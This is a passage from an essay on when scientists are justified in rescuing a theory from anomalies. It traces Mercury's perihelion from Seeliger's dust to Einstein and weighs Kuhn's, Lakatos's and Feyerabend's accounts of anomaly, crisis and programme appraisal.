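### Seeliger's dust

In 1906 the Munich astronomer Hugo von Seeliger attributed the planets' unexplained motions to the dust that produces the zodiacal light, a faint glow that extends from the Sun along the plane of the planets. He modelled the dust as two flattened clouds, a dense one inside Mercury's orbit and a thin one reaching beyond the Earth's. Newcomb had considered similar matter in 1895 without finding a version that fitted, but Seeliger's model had more quantities to adjust. He chose the clouds' densities and the tilt of the inner cloud to match the motions, and he also allowed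 the frame of reference in which astronomers measured them to rotate slowly.

Unlike Vulcan, the dust had the advantage of being visible, as the zodiacal light, but astronomers could not work out its mass from that light. A given mass of fine grains reflects far more sunlight than the same mass of coarse ones, so a supporter could reconcile a heavy cloud with a faint glow by assuming larger grains. This made the hypothesis much less testable than a planet, a flattened Sun or Hall's law. Seeliger's success with the other planets was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because one of the discrepancies he explained, for Venus, later disappeared.

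Smith writes that Brown's limit of 1903 left no physically viable way to reconcile Mercury with Newton's theory. That seems too strong, because Seeliger published his proposal three years later and many astronomers took it seriously. Erwin Freundlich was still arguing against Newtonian explanations of Mercury's orbit in 1915.

### Why astronomers kept Newton's law

According to Smith, astronomers rarely treated a gap between calculation and observation as evidence against Newton. They used it to find out what they had left out of the calculation. Their procedure went roughly like this:

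1. Calculate an orbit on the assumption that Newton's law holds and that only the known bodies and forces matter.
2. Compare it with observation and look for a systematic discrepancy.
3. Find a physical cause for the discrepancy, and check that this cause also has some other observable effect.
4. Add the cause to the calculation and start again, looking for smaller discrepancies.

Smith thinks this was a severe test of the law, because each new cause had to be compatible with all the earlier ones. If the law were wrong, astronomers should eventually have found a discrepancy for which they could confirm no cause. They could detect Mercury's 43 arcseconds only after subtracting about 532 arcseconds for the other planets and more than 5,000 for the slow wobble of the Earth's axis.

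A discrepancy without a known cause may simply take more time to explain. Newcomb, who died in 1909, spent decades on two, the one in Mercury's orbit and a slow wandering of the Moon. Brown's finished theory of the Moon, published in 1919, contained more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity and one extra term added only to match the observations. Harold Spencer Jones found the cause of the Moon's wandering in 1939. Astronomers had been using the Earth's rotation as their clock, and it is slightly irregular. An irregular clock should make every body seem to stray in proportion to its speed, and Spencer Jones showed that Mercury strayed in step with the Moon, by about a third as much.

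In 1909, astronomers could not tell from the two discrepancies that explaining Mercury's would require changing Newton's law and explaining the Moon's would not. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who makes the same point about several anomalies of the period. Smith therefore explains why it was reasonable to keep looking for unseen causes, but not how long to look before concluding that the law was wrong.

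The philosopher William Harper also defends the astronomers. In *Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein*, Harper (2007) argues that under Newton's method, a theory must make accurate predictions, and the phenomena must also provide accurate measurements of the quantities in the theory. He thinks the classical response to Mercury's orbit followed this method, and that the method also supports the change from Newton's theory to Einstein's.

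Harper's standard helps explain why Hall's law failed. If the exponent in the law of gravity is a constant, different orbits should give the same value. Mercury's orbit gave 2.00000016, but the Moon's gave at most 2.00000004. Seeliger's hypothesis also did badly by this standard, because nobody had a second way to measure the density of his clouds.

### Einstein's calculation

Einstein began work on gravity because Newton's theory conflicted with special relativity, as Nautilus explains. But he used Mercury to check his attempts, and in 1913 a draft of the new theory gave Mercury an extra motion of only 18 arcseconds per century. Will (2018), in *A new general relativistic contribution to Mercury's perihelion advance*, says this failure finally led Einstein to reject the draft, though he had kept working on it for two years after he learned of the problem.

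In November 1915 the final theory gave 43. In modern notation, the extra movement of the perihelion on each orbit, measured in radians, is

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)].

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is Mercury's average distance from the Sun and e measures how elongated its orbit is. Astronomers and physicists had already measured all of these for other reasons. Substituting their values gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over 415 orbits.

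Le Verrier could adjust Vulcan's mass, Hall his exponent and Seeliger his densities, and each chose values that gave the right answer. Einstein's formula had no such value to adjust. He could discard a theory that gave the wrong number, as he did with the draft, but he could not adjust it to turn 18 into 43. This made his result much stronger evidence than any of the earlier fits, even though he knew in advance what the answer should be.

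The lack of an adjustable quantity also made general relativity easier to refute. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke and his colleagues claimed that the Sun was flattened enough to account for about 4 of the 43 arcseconds. General relativity already accounted for all 43 and could not be adjusted to predict fewer, so the claim, if correct, would have refuted it. Later measurements showed that the Sun's shape contributes less than 0.03 arcseconds.

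The table compares the predictions of Hall's law and Einstein's theory with the unexplained motion of each planet's perihelion, in arcseconds per century. The figures come from Smith.

| Planet | Unexplained in 1895 | Hall's law, as Newcomb applied it | General relativity | Unexplained, later measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.37 | 42.98 | 43.11 ± 0.45 |
| Venus | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 16.98 | 8.61 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
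| Earth | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 10.45 | 3.84 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Mars | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 5.55 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

On the planetary data Einstein had, Hall's law did at least as well as general relativity, and it did better for Mars. Einstein admitted that his figures for the Earth and Mars were lower than the astronomers' values, but he suspected that only Mercury's extra motion was well established, and later measurements support him. In 1915 the main evidence against Hall's law was still the Moon's motion.

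### When Vulcan failed and when Newton's law failed

A single planet large enough to explain Mercury's orbit was already doubtful in 1860, and by about 1880 astronomers had good reason to reject it. The objects that observers reported after searching near the Sun during a total eclipse were far too faint to be such a planet. By the mid-1890s, Hall and Newcomb had both turned to other explanations. The Lick photographs then ruled out much smaller planets too, but by then few explanations of the anomaly depended on such planets.

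The case against Newton's law took longer to develop. In 1880, someone who had correctly given up on Vulcan still had no good reason to give up on Newton's law. From the mid-1890s it was reasonable to suspect the law, since the obvious unseen causes had failed and Newcomb had confirmed the anomaly, but the evidence didn't justify more than suspicion. Brown's 1903 result counted against the best-developed alternative to the inverse-square law, and Seeliger's dust hypothesis, though hard to test, had not been refuted.

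That changed in November 1915, when astronomers could compare Newton's law with a theory that explained the anomaly and also matched Newton's law wherever gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. The match mattered because the 43 arcseconds were what remained after astronomers used Newton's law to calculate the other planets' pulls. That remainder would have been meaningless if the new theory had noticeably changed the calculation.

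Even then the matter was not quite settled, because Mercury's orbit was the only observational evidence for general relativity until astronomers measured the bending of starlight at the eclipse of 1919. In the late 1910s the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys questioned the theory because it did not explain Newcomb's discrepancy in the orbit of Venus. His objection was fair at the time, since nobody knew until the 1950s that the discrepancy was not real.

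## Long-lived anomalies and Kuhn's account of when they become serious

Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's theory for 56 years before Einstein explained it. Astronomers had put up with other discrepancies for even longer, some of which had nothing to do with the law of gravity. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, gives the best-known account of why scientists tolerate anomalies and when they stop.

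### Puzzles and crises

Kuhn calls the theory, methods and model solutions that a field shares its "paradigm". Normal science is research that takes the paradigm for granted and works on the problems it leaves open. Kuhn calls these puzzles, because the scientist assumes that a solution exists. If a result is nowhere near the expected one, the fault is usually the scientist's, and colleagues will see blaming the paradigm as an excuse.

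Kuhn holds that every theory faces anomalies all the time. The few that seem to have none, such as geometric optics, have stopped producing research problems and become tools for engineers. The same observation can be a puzzle to one scientist and evidence against the theory to another. Joseph Priestley thought he had solved a problem within the phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a substance, while Antoine Lavoisier took the same problem as a reason to reject the theory. A scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly would get little done, so scientists leave most of them for later. Kuhn also claims that scientists never give up a paradigm because of anomalies alone, but only when they have another to replace it.

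Some anomalies do bring on a crisis, and he describes several circumstances that can make this happen:

- The anomaly challenges a fundamental principle. Physicists who accepted James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism had this trouble with the question of whether moving bodies drag the ether along.
- It blocks an important application. The faults in Ptolemy's astronomy mattered partly because people needed it for the calendar and for astrology.
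- Progress elsewhere makes it harder to ignore. Changes of weight in chemical reactions became a pressing problem once chemists had learned to handle gases.
- It has resisted solution for a long time, as the remaining errors in Ptolemy's system had by the time of Copernicus.

Kuhn thinks there are probably other circumstances that make an anomaly serious, and that several usually combine. He says there is "probably no fully general answer" to what makes an anomaly worth concerted attention. His list describes when scientists start to worry, and he doesn't claim that it identifies false theories.

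In a crisis, more of the field's leading scientists work on the anomaly. Their first attempts stay close to the accepted rules, but later ones modify the theory, each in a different way, and none works well enough to convince the rest of the field. Researchers begin to disagree about what the theory says and to question solutions they had accepted. They try experiments just to see what will happen, propose speculative theories that they can easily abandon, and take up philosophy and thought experiments. The crisis can end in three ways: the old methods may resolve the anomaly, scientists may leave it for a later generation with better tools, or a new paradigm may replace the old one. Because the first two outcomes keep the theory, scientists can't conclude from a crisis alone that the theory will be replaced.

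### The Moon's apogee

The Moon's apogee, the point of its orbit farthest from the Earth, moves round the Earth about once every nine years. Newton could account for only half of this motion. Kuhn uses the case as an example of justified patience, since the discrepancy lasted some sixty years and the law of gravity survived it.

The problem mattered in practice because the largest correction in predicting the Moon's position, which can reach six or seven degrees, depends on how far the Moon is from its apogee. *Une brève Histoire de la mécanique céleste* (2022), a history from the French institute for celestial mechanics (IMCCE), quotes Clairaut's view in 1747 that Newton's theory would be condemned without appeal if it missed the apogee's motion by more than the errors of observation.

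Both the Earth and the Sun pull on the Moon, and no exact formula describes the orbit of a body under two such pulls. Clairaut therefore began with a trial orbit, an ellipse that slowly turns:

k/r = 1 − e cos(mv)

Here r is the Moon's distance, v is its angle from the apogee, e measures how elongated the ellipse is and k sets its size. If m is exactly 1, the ellipse stays where it is, and if m is slightly less, the apogee advances by (1 − m) × 360° on each revolution. Clairaut put this orbit into the equations that included the Sun's pull. He got back the same turning ellipse plus a few extra terms, each less than a hundredth the size of the leading one, which suggested that the trial orbit was good enough. The value of m was 0.995828, so the apogee should advance by 1.5 degrees per revolution and take 18 years to go round.

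On 15 November 1747 he told a public meeting of the Academy of Sciences in Paris that the inverse-square law needed a second term, which would weaken with the cube of the distance. This term would matter at the Moon's distance but be almost zero at the Sun's.

Kuhn writes that nobody took such proposals very seriously, but the evidence from the time suggests otherwise. Bodenmann (2010), in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*, reports that Leonhard Euler, the leading mathematician of the age, had told the Berlin Academy that June that the law needed correcting. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, the third mathematician working on the problem, kept the law but added a magnetic force. In *Extract of a Letter from Professor Euler, of Berlin*, which the Royal Society heard in October 1751, Euler admitted that he had believed until then that Newton's theory failed for the apogee. Even Whewell's *History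 of the Inductive Sciences*, which Kuhn cites for the episode, mentions the "disquietude" that the discrepancy caused.

Clairaut's critics were right that the inverse-square law would survive, but some of their arguments were poor. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, fairly objected that people could adapt a law with added terms to every new difficulty, but he also insisted that a single physical quality can vary only according to a single term. That argument would have counted equally against general relativity, which affects a planet's orbit much as an added inverse-fourth-power force would. Patrick Murdocke, in *A Letter from the Rev. Patrick Murdocke, F. R. S.* (1751), claimed to have suspected an error because a law with two terms would give the same force at two different distances. This is false if both terms attract and weaken with distance, as Clairaut's did. Murdocke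 also wrote his letter almost a year after Clairaut had admitted his mistake.

Euler raised a better objection, pointing out that the new term would be large enough at Mercury's distance from the Sun to spoil the predictions for that planet. He was testing the proposal on a body Clairaut had not designed it for, much as Brown later tested Hall's law on the Moon.

In 1748 Clairaut repeated the calculation with the small extra terms included in the trial orbit. The shape of the orbit hardly changed, but m fell to 0.99164, which matched the observed advance of just over three degrees per revolution. He sent the result to London and Paris under seal so that nobody could claim to have corrected him, and announced it on 17 May 1749.

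Modern notation shows why such small terms mattered. For a nearly circular orbit, the apogee's advance on each revolution, as a fraction of a full turn, is approximately

(3/4)q² + (225/32)q³ + (4071/128)q⁴ + …

where q is the length of the month divided by the length of the year, about 0.075. The first term gives 1.51 degrees, the second 1.06 and the third 0.36. Each extra power of q should make a term about 13 times smaller, but the coefficient of the second term is more than nine times that of the first, which nearly cancels the reduction.

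Nobody knew this in 1747, but everyone working on the problem knew that the calculation was an approximation, which was a good reason to take it further before changing the law. Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert had also probably all stopped at a similar stage, so their agreement was little better evidence against the law than a single failure would have been.

If d'Alembert had been right about magnetism, Newton's law would also have survived, because, as Smith points out, the theory did not require gravity to be the only force acting on the Moon.

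Euler then went too far the other way. In an essay of 1752, which Smith quotes, he wrote that if calculations from Newton's theory disagreed with observation, one would always be justified in doubting the calculations rather than the theory. This was sensible advice for most of the next 160 years, but it would have misled astronomers about Mercury.

### The missing stellar parallax

Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, an effect called parallax. Earlier astronomers generally placed the stars just beyond Saturn, where the shift would have been several degrees each way. Copernicus had to put them much farther out to explain why nobody saw the shift.

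This rescue became harder to accept as observations improved. In the late 16th century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe measured positions to about one arcminute and still found no parallax. If he would have noticed a total shift of one arcminute, the stars had to be at least 700 times as far away as Saturn, and there seemed to be no reason for so much empty space.

Tycho also had an argument from the size of the stars. A moderately bright star looks like a small disc to the naked eye, and Tycho put its width at about an arcminute. But the Earth's orbit would look less than an arcminute wide from a star that showed no shift. The star would therefore have to be wider than the Earth's orbit, or more than 200 times as wide as the Sun. This was a serious objection by the standards of the time, because it showed that the rescue had a second consequence, which looked absurd.

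The faulty auxiliary hypothesis was that the stars' visible discs were real. In the 1630s the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades and noticed that the stars vanished at once instead of fading as the Moon's edge crossed them. This meant they had to be far smaller than they looked. The discs come from the way light behaves in the eye, the telescope and the air.

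Later astronomers mistakenly reported finding parallax. Robert Hooke announced a shift of about half an arcminute in 1674, and John Flamsteed a similar one for the Pole Star in the 1690s. Mistaken sightings occurred both here, where the hypothesis was true, and in the case of Vulcan, where it was false, so they are little help in judging whether a rescue is right.

In the 1720s James Bradley looked for parallax in the star Hooke had used. He found a yearly shift of about 20 arcseconds each way, but it was three months out of step with the shift parallax would produce. He worked out that the Earth's motion changes the direction from which starlight seems to arrive, just as rain seems to slant towards someone running through it. The shift was direct evidence that the Earth moves. Bradley also thought he would have noticed a parallax of one arcsecond, which would put the star at least 200,000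 times as far away as the Sun.

Friedrich Bessel finally measured a parallax in 1838. He chose the faint star 61 Cygni because it moves across the sky unusually fast, which suggested that it was close. His figure of 0.31 arcseconds puts the star about 660,000 times as far away as the Sun. The total shift was about a hundredth of the smallest shift Tycho could have seen.

By then hardly any astronomer doubted that the Earth moved. Johannes Kepler's laws, Newton's mechanics and Bradley's discovery had settled the question, and astronomers treated the missing parallax as a problem for instrument makers, which in Kuhn's terms means they had shelved it. But Tycho had been reasonable to count the missing parallax against Copernicus in the 1580s, when none of this evidence existed.

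### Age, size and resistance to effort

The table sets these two anomalies beside those of Uranus and Mercury.

| Anomaly | Duration | Size | What astronomers finally changed | What contemporaries expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon's apogee | 1687–1749, 62 years | Half the observed motion | The calculation | Clairaut and Euler expected to change the law; other Newtonians expected it to survive |
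| Stellar parallax | 1543–1838, 295 years | The whole effect missing | The assumed distance of the stars | Opinion was divided at first; after 1700 nearly all expected to find a shift |
| Uranus | 1821–1846, 25 years | Two arcminutes by 1844 | The list of planets | By the late 1830s most who gave a view favoured an outer planet |
| Mercury | 1859–1915, 56 years | 43 arcseconds per century, about 7 per cent of the perihelion's motion | The law of gravity | At first an unseen body; after 1895 there was no agreement |

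Astronomers could not have identified Mercury's anomaly as the serious one by its age. The problem of the Moon's apogee had lasted longer than Mercury's would when Clairaut solved it, and the missing parallax lasted five times as long as Mercury's. Size would have been a worse guide, since the apogee discrepancy was enormous and Mercury's was tiny. Capable people failed for decades to solve any of the four anomalies, so that difficulty would not have set Mercury's apart either.

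Kuhn's signs of crisis are no more reliable. Between 1747 and 1749 mathematicians proposed competing modifications of Newton's theory, much as Kuhn describes, and the theory survived. Astronomers also proposed several incompatible explanations for Mercury's anomalous motion, yet Kuhn denies that this anomaly helped cause the crisis that led to relativity. He says that nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of it. This is too strong, given Hall's proposal and Newcomb's use of it, although Einstein did start from a different problem.

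Mercury's anomaly differs from the others in how thoroughly astronomers had checked the auxiliary hypotheses. In 1747 the obvious explanation was that the calculation was only approximate, in Tycho's day nobody knew how far away the stars were, and in the 1840s nobody had properly searched the space beyond Uranus. By 1895 the most natural explanations of Mercury's motion had failed, and better data had made the discrepancy larger. Kuhn comes close to this point when he treats separately the anomalies for which a simple mistake no longer seems possible. Astronomers could have asked at the time how well the auxiliary hypotheses had been checked, but this test is not reliable. In 1909 the Moon's unexplained wandering looked much like Mercury's anomaly, but it turned out to come from the Earth's irregular rotation.

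Four cases can't establish any such rule, because only one of the theories fell. Any feature that ranks Mercury first will seem to have predicted the outcome, and an irrelevant feature has a one in four chance of ranking it first. Someone who tried five irrelevant and unrelated features would have a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. The cases are also all famous and all from astronomy, and three of them concern the same law.

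Smith's history of gravity research gives a better idea of how often an anomaly means that a theory is wrong. He finds only one period in three centuries without a widely recognised discrepancy between Newton's theory and observation, the thirty years or so after 1788. Of all the discrepancies, only Mercury's overturned the theory. He lists 13 possible reasons why a calculated orbit might disagree with an observed one, including bad data, an imprecise mass for a planet and an error in the theory of gravity. Some discrepancies disappeared. In the late 20th century, small errors in the predicted motion of Uranus led people to search for a tenth planet, until Myles Standish showed in 1993 that the errors vanished with a more accurate mass for Neptune. An astronomer who always defended Newton's law would therefore usually have been right, but would have been wrong about Mercury.

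### Group psychology and shared values

If there is no rule for deciding when an anomaly is serious, it may seem that a theory falls simply when enough scientists lose faith in it. Kuhn invited this reading by comparing changes of paradigm to political revolutions and writing that no standard is higher than the assent of the relevant community. On his account, each side argues from its own paradigm, so it can persuade but cannot compel anyone who doesn't already accept that paradigm. Lakatos complained in 1970 that this made scientific change a matter of "mob psychology". If he was right, we can ask whether scientists came to agree about a rescue, but not whether they judged it well.

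Kuhn had already answered similar charges in a postscript that he wrote for the book in 1969. He gave a fuller reply in a 1973 lecture, "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", where he said that scientists in every period share at least five standards for a good theory:

- accuracy, or agreement with observation;
- consistency, both internally and with other accepted theories;
- scope, or consequences beyond what the theory was meant to explain;
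- simplicity;
- fruitfulness, or success in leading to new findings.

He called these "values" because they guide a choice without determining it. People can apply the same value differently, and the values can conflict. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, and it clashed with the accepted physics of falling bodies. It was simpler in that it explained the planets' backward motions with fewer circles, but it did not make the calculations easier. Two astronomers who held all five values could therefore rationally disagree about the two systems in 1550.

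The same goes for the dispute of 1747. Clairaut gave up some simplicity to gain accuracy for the Moon, Buffon refused to make that trade, and Euler objected that it would reduce accuracy elsewhere. Kuhn thought such disagreement was useful. Few theories would survive long enough to develop if everyone abandoned them at the first serious anomaly, but if everyone waited for certainty, nobody would work on the alternatives.

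This answers part of the objection. Scientists who appeal to accuracy or scope give reasons that their opponents also recognise, and others can check their claims. Euler's point about Mercury was good whether or not anybody agreed with him. But the five values have no weights, so they don't settle which side had the better case when accuracy favoured one and simplicity the other. They also set no limit on how long a theory may fail before its supporters should give it up, although Kuhn himself demanded of Lakatos a standard that scientists could apply at the time.

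## Lakatos against instant rationality, and Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos thought he had the standard that Kuhn's five values failed to supply, because whether a research programme is progressive or degenerating does not depend on what the scientific community believes about it. But he also argued that nobody can apply this standard quickly, and his critics asked how it could help a scientist who has to decide now.

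### Why verdicts take time

His fullest statement is a long paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave 1970), a volume he edited with the philosopher Alan Musgrave. The paper attacks several versions of instant rationality, including the hope of calculating at once how well the evidence supports a theory and the hope of rejecting a theory as soon as an experiment goes against it. The argument runs roughly like this:

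1. Anyone can check fairly soon whether a change to a theory adds predictions, but confirming one may take decades. A programme therefore needs confirmed predictions only now and then.
2. Young programmes need protection. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, lagged behind an older theory for decades. It overtook its rival only in 1905, when it explained why tiny particles jitter in a liquid. Scientists should shelter a new programme for a while if it would count as progressive in the absence of its stronger rival.
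3. A degenerating programme can recover, so degeneration alone is not a sufficient reason to drop it. A sufficient reason is a rival that explains the old programme's successes and goes on to predict more.
4. No experiment can end a programme at a stroke, because its supporters may later explain the result. Scientists call an experiment crucial only after those supporters have failed for a long time and a rival has succeeded.

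A programme's poor record can be a weak guide to the merit of its latest change, as the last years of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom show. In Bohr's 1913 theory, an atom emits light when an electron jumps from one permitted orbit to another. By the early 1920s the programme was degenerating. Its formula for the light from simple molecules contained the square of a whole number, m², and when measurements disagreed, physicists replaced m² with m(m + 1). The new formula fitted the data, but Lakatos calls the change ad hoc. Yet wave mechanics, which soon replaced Bohr's theory, derives m(m + 1) from a general equation.

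In 1925 Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck explained some puzzling pairs of spectral lines by supposing that the electron spins. Taken literally, this meant that the electron's surface moved faster than light. Ralph Kronig had thought of the idea earlier but had not published it, because he considered it inadmissible and had good reason to. Electron spin is now a standard part of physics, although physicists no longer picture a rotating ball.

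### Michelson's experiment and the neutrino

Lakatos's main example of a crucial experiment is Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment. Michelson had first tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether in 1881. He found none and announced that he had refuted Augustin Fresnel's theory, in which the Earth moves through an ether at rest. He thought the result proved George Stokes's theory, in which the Earth drags the nearby ether along. Lorentz then showed that Michelson had expected twice the effect that Fresnel's theory predicted, so the 1881 experiment had not decided between the two theories.

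The 1887 experiment also found no motion. But Stokes's theory implied that the ether should stream past at greater heights, and when Michelson looked for this in 1897 he found nothing. He went back to Fresnel's theory and was willing to accept Lorentz's contraction hypothesis to save it. A respected textbook of 1902 called the ether almost certain. Michelson won the 1907 Nobel Prize for his precision instruments, and the presentation speeches did not mention the 1887 experiment. On Lakatos's account, physicists recognised the experiment's importance about 25 years after it was done, once Einstein's special theory of relativity had explained the result and predicted much else.

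This history supports a narrower conclusion than the one Lakatos draws. Physicists needed Einstein's theory before they could call the experiment crucial, but they didn't need it to see that the attempts to explain the result were going badly. Lorentz admitted he could not test his version of the contraction hypothesis. FitzGerald's version was testable, and Lakatos reports that several experiments soon went against it. By 1904, someone who didn't know what would replace the ether could still have pointed out that these rescues had yielded no confirmed prediction.

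The neutrino is a harder case. In beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, a nucleus emits an electron, and these electrons seemed to carry away too little energy. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried the rest, which saved conservation of energy much as Neptune had saved Newton's law. In 1936 an experiment by Robert Shankland seemed to show that energy was not conserved in collisions between light and electrons. Paul Dirac welcomed the result and mocked the neutrino. Bohr defended the particle, citing the growing agreement between experiments and Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay.

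Lakatos thinks Bohr exaggerated. The best-studied radioactive source, radium E, flatly contradicted Fermi's first theory, and Lakatos believes nobody in 1936 could have found any serious sign of progress. Radium E later turned out to be a special case, and physicists detected the neutrino in 1956. Bohr was right, but Lakatos's test did not support him at the time. Even in 1970, 14 years after the detection, Lakatos wrote that the verdict on the programme after 1950 was not clear.

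### The record so far

Lakatos still thought that some programmes are better than others. At any date, one can ask whether a programme's recent changes have added predictions, whether observers have confirmed any of them, and whether a rival explains as much and predicts more. The answers rest on the evidence available at the time and can change later, and he concedes that scientists may take years to recognise that a result was novel.

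Lakatos also thought a single change was easier to judge than a whole programme. Experiments often decide between one version of a theory and the next, and dropping the loser is then fairly routine, although its supporters can still question the theory behind the instruments. This fits the history of attempts to explain Mercury's orbit, where astronomers had good reason to reject a single large planet by about 1880, 35 years before they had good reason to reject Newton's law. Lakatos's case against instant rationality is therefore much stronger for programmes than for individual rescues.

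Kuhn replied in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume that Lakatos had to supply criteria scientists could use at the time to distinguish a degenerating programme from a progressive one. Otherwise, Kuhn thought, Lakatos had told them nothing. The programmes' records so far meet this demand only for judging which has been doing better. They don't show which will succeed, and that is mainly what a scientist choosing what to work on wants to know.

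### Feyerabend's dilemma

In his chapter in the same book, Feyerabend argues that a standard which gives theories time to develop has no practical force unless it limits how long scientists may wait before acting on a bad record. But he also asks, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Any limit is open to Lakatos's own objection to instant rejection, that the programme might have recovered soon afterwards.

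Even a fifty-year limit would have been too short for Prout's proposal about atomic weights, because almost a century passed before the discovery of isotopes explained its most stubborn anomaly. Without a limit, the standard never requires anyone to give up a theory, and Feyerabend called it a "verbal ornament". He thought science is, and should be, less rational than Lakatos admitted, so he was not asking for a stricter rule.

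The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the second half of the dilemma using Feyerabend's comparison with political anarchism. If the police may call people criminal or law-abiding but can never arrest anyone, it is hard to see how the state differs from one with no police.

### Appraisal, advice and money

Lakatos responded by separating appraisal from advice. Motterlini (2002), in *Reconstructing Lakatos*, quotes Lakatos's 1971 reply to critics, where he says he can judge whether scientists have made progress but cannot tell them where to look for more. In 1973 he wrote that "appraisal does not imply advice" and that scientists are free to choose which programme to work on. He required only that supporters of a degenerating programme admit its failures. He thought scientists could rationally take a risk as long as they did not deceive themselves about its size.

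This duty partly answers the charge that his standard forbids nothing, because it forbids misrepresenting the record. A supporter of Vulcan in 1880 could keep looking for the planet, but could not claim that the sightings since 1860 had strengthened the case. Honest records also help people outside the field, who may have no other way to learn how often a programme's predictions have failed.

The comparison with the police is also a little unfair, because a judgement can be useful without being an order. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella without telling them to. Lakatos's appraisals would help in the same way if progressive programmes usually went on to do better than degenerating ones. He gives examples of both kinds but doesn't estimate how often a programme's past record predicts its future. We shouldn't assume that the link is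 strong, because one of his students judged the hereditarian programme in intelligence research better than its rival, and new data later favoured the rival.

Lakatos's remarks on journals and funding fit badly with the claim that he gives no advice. In 1971 he wrote that people who stick to a degenerating programme can do so mostly in private. He said editors should refuse their papers, which would only restate their position or explain away the evidence with ad hoc adjustments of language, and research foundations should refuse them money. Motterlini reports Feyerabend's complaint that Lakatos wavered between a conservative use of his standards and one that amounted to "anything goes". In the conservative use, Feyerabend said, Lakatos enforced the standards by making degenerating programmes hard to pursue in practice, instead of arguing for the standards.

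The advice to editors is easier to defend, since an editor can reject an empty paper from any programme and accept a good one from a programme in trouble. But refusing money can prevent the recovery that Lakatos says is always possible. Prout's defenders needed laboratories to purify their samples, and physicists needed a nuclear reactor to detect the neutrino. If funders cut off every programme with a bad record, they face the first half of Feyerabend's dilemma, even if scientists remain free to think about whatever they like.

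In a 1976 paper on the problem, Musgrave distinguished two Lakatoses. One draws advice more or less directly from his appraisals, while the other gives no advice and has gone a long way towards Feyerabend's anarchism. Lakatos never said clearly which he was. Feyerabend sent him successive drafts of the argument during the last six years of Lakatos's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, which Musgrave co-wrote and which was last revised in June 2026, the surviving letters contain no developed answer, only jokes about how thoroughly Lakatos would demolish his friend. The article mentions Musgrave's own attempt at an answer and still calls the problem open.

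Part of the dilemma disappears if support doesn't have to be all or nothing. Suppose that a programme on the right track has a 10 per cent chance each year of producing a confirmed novel prediction, that one on the wrong track has no chance, and that at the start the two are equally likely. After n years without success, the probability that the programme is on the right track is

0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ).

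This comes to 26 per cent after ten years, 11 per cent after twenty and 4 per cent after thirty. The programme does not suddenly become unreasonable in any particular year, but its funders have a reason to give it a little less each year. That is a fair reply to anyone who asks why they should not wait longer.

The reply depends on the assumption that a sound programme has a 10 per cent chance of success each year. If the chance were only 2 per cent, the probability that a programme was sound would still be 35 per cent after thirty years without a success. Supporters and critics could then agree about the whole record and still disagree about whether to continue. The calculation also assumes that false theories never make successful novel predictions, but Lakatos thought they sometimes do.

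### Zahar's change to the meaning of novelty

A theory's record depends on which predictions count as novel. Lakatos's first definition excluded facts already known. By that definition, Einstein's new theory would have had no confirmed novel prediction in November 1915, and a follower of Lakatos would have had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to call it progressive.

Lakatos accepted Zahar's amendment in a paper they wrote together on Copernicus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the amendment counts a fact as novel for a programme if none of the programme's rivals predicts it and either the fact was previously unknown or the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Lakatos and Zahar hold that Mercury's orbit meets this test, and they describe the result as an unexpected present from Karl Schwarzschild, who found an exact solution to Einstein's equations.

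But Einstein calculated the 43 arcseconds himself before Schwarzschild published anything on the theory, and Mercury had already helped persuade him to give up his earlier draft. So whether he devised the theory to explain Mercury depends on which of his reasons one counts, and one has to read his letters and notebooks to find out. Two physicists could even publish the same equations and deserve different verdicts because only one had started from Mercury.

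Lakatos had already accepted something like this in 1970, when he noted that the same theories and the same evidence can form a progressive series or a degenerating one, depending on whether the theories or the evidence came first. This is reasonable, since a theory built to fit a fact will fit it whether or not the theory is true. But it means a critic who has only the finished theory and the data may be unable to tell how well the programme is doing.

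A narrower version of Zahar's condition avoids most of this trouble. It excludes a fact only if the theorist used it to set some quantity in the theory. Mercury's orbit then counts in favour of Einstein's theory but not of Hall's law, and readers could check this when the papers were published, Hall's in 1894 and Einstein's in 1915. The condition about rivals must be narrowed in the same way, because Hall's law also gave the right figure for Mercury, though only because he had fitted it. Read this way, Zahar's change makes some verdicts possible sooner, because old facts can support a theory on the day it appears.

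### Branahl's stagnant programmes

Zahar's change doesn't help when a programme explains no old facts that its rivals cannot, and nobody is able to test its new predictions. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that such a programme is neither progressive nor degenerating and proposes a third category for it. His main examples come from fundamental physics, where some theories concern energies billions of times higher than any accelerator can reach. He calls a programme stagnant if it meets four conditions:

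1. It has gone without empirical success for so long that its own researchers see this as a problem.
2. No rival is making progress on the same questions.
3. The obstacle lies outside the programme, in the limits of technology, money or human ability, and not in bad predictions, bad methods or a badly posed problem.
4. The questions are too important to abandon.

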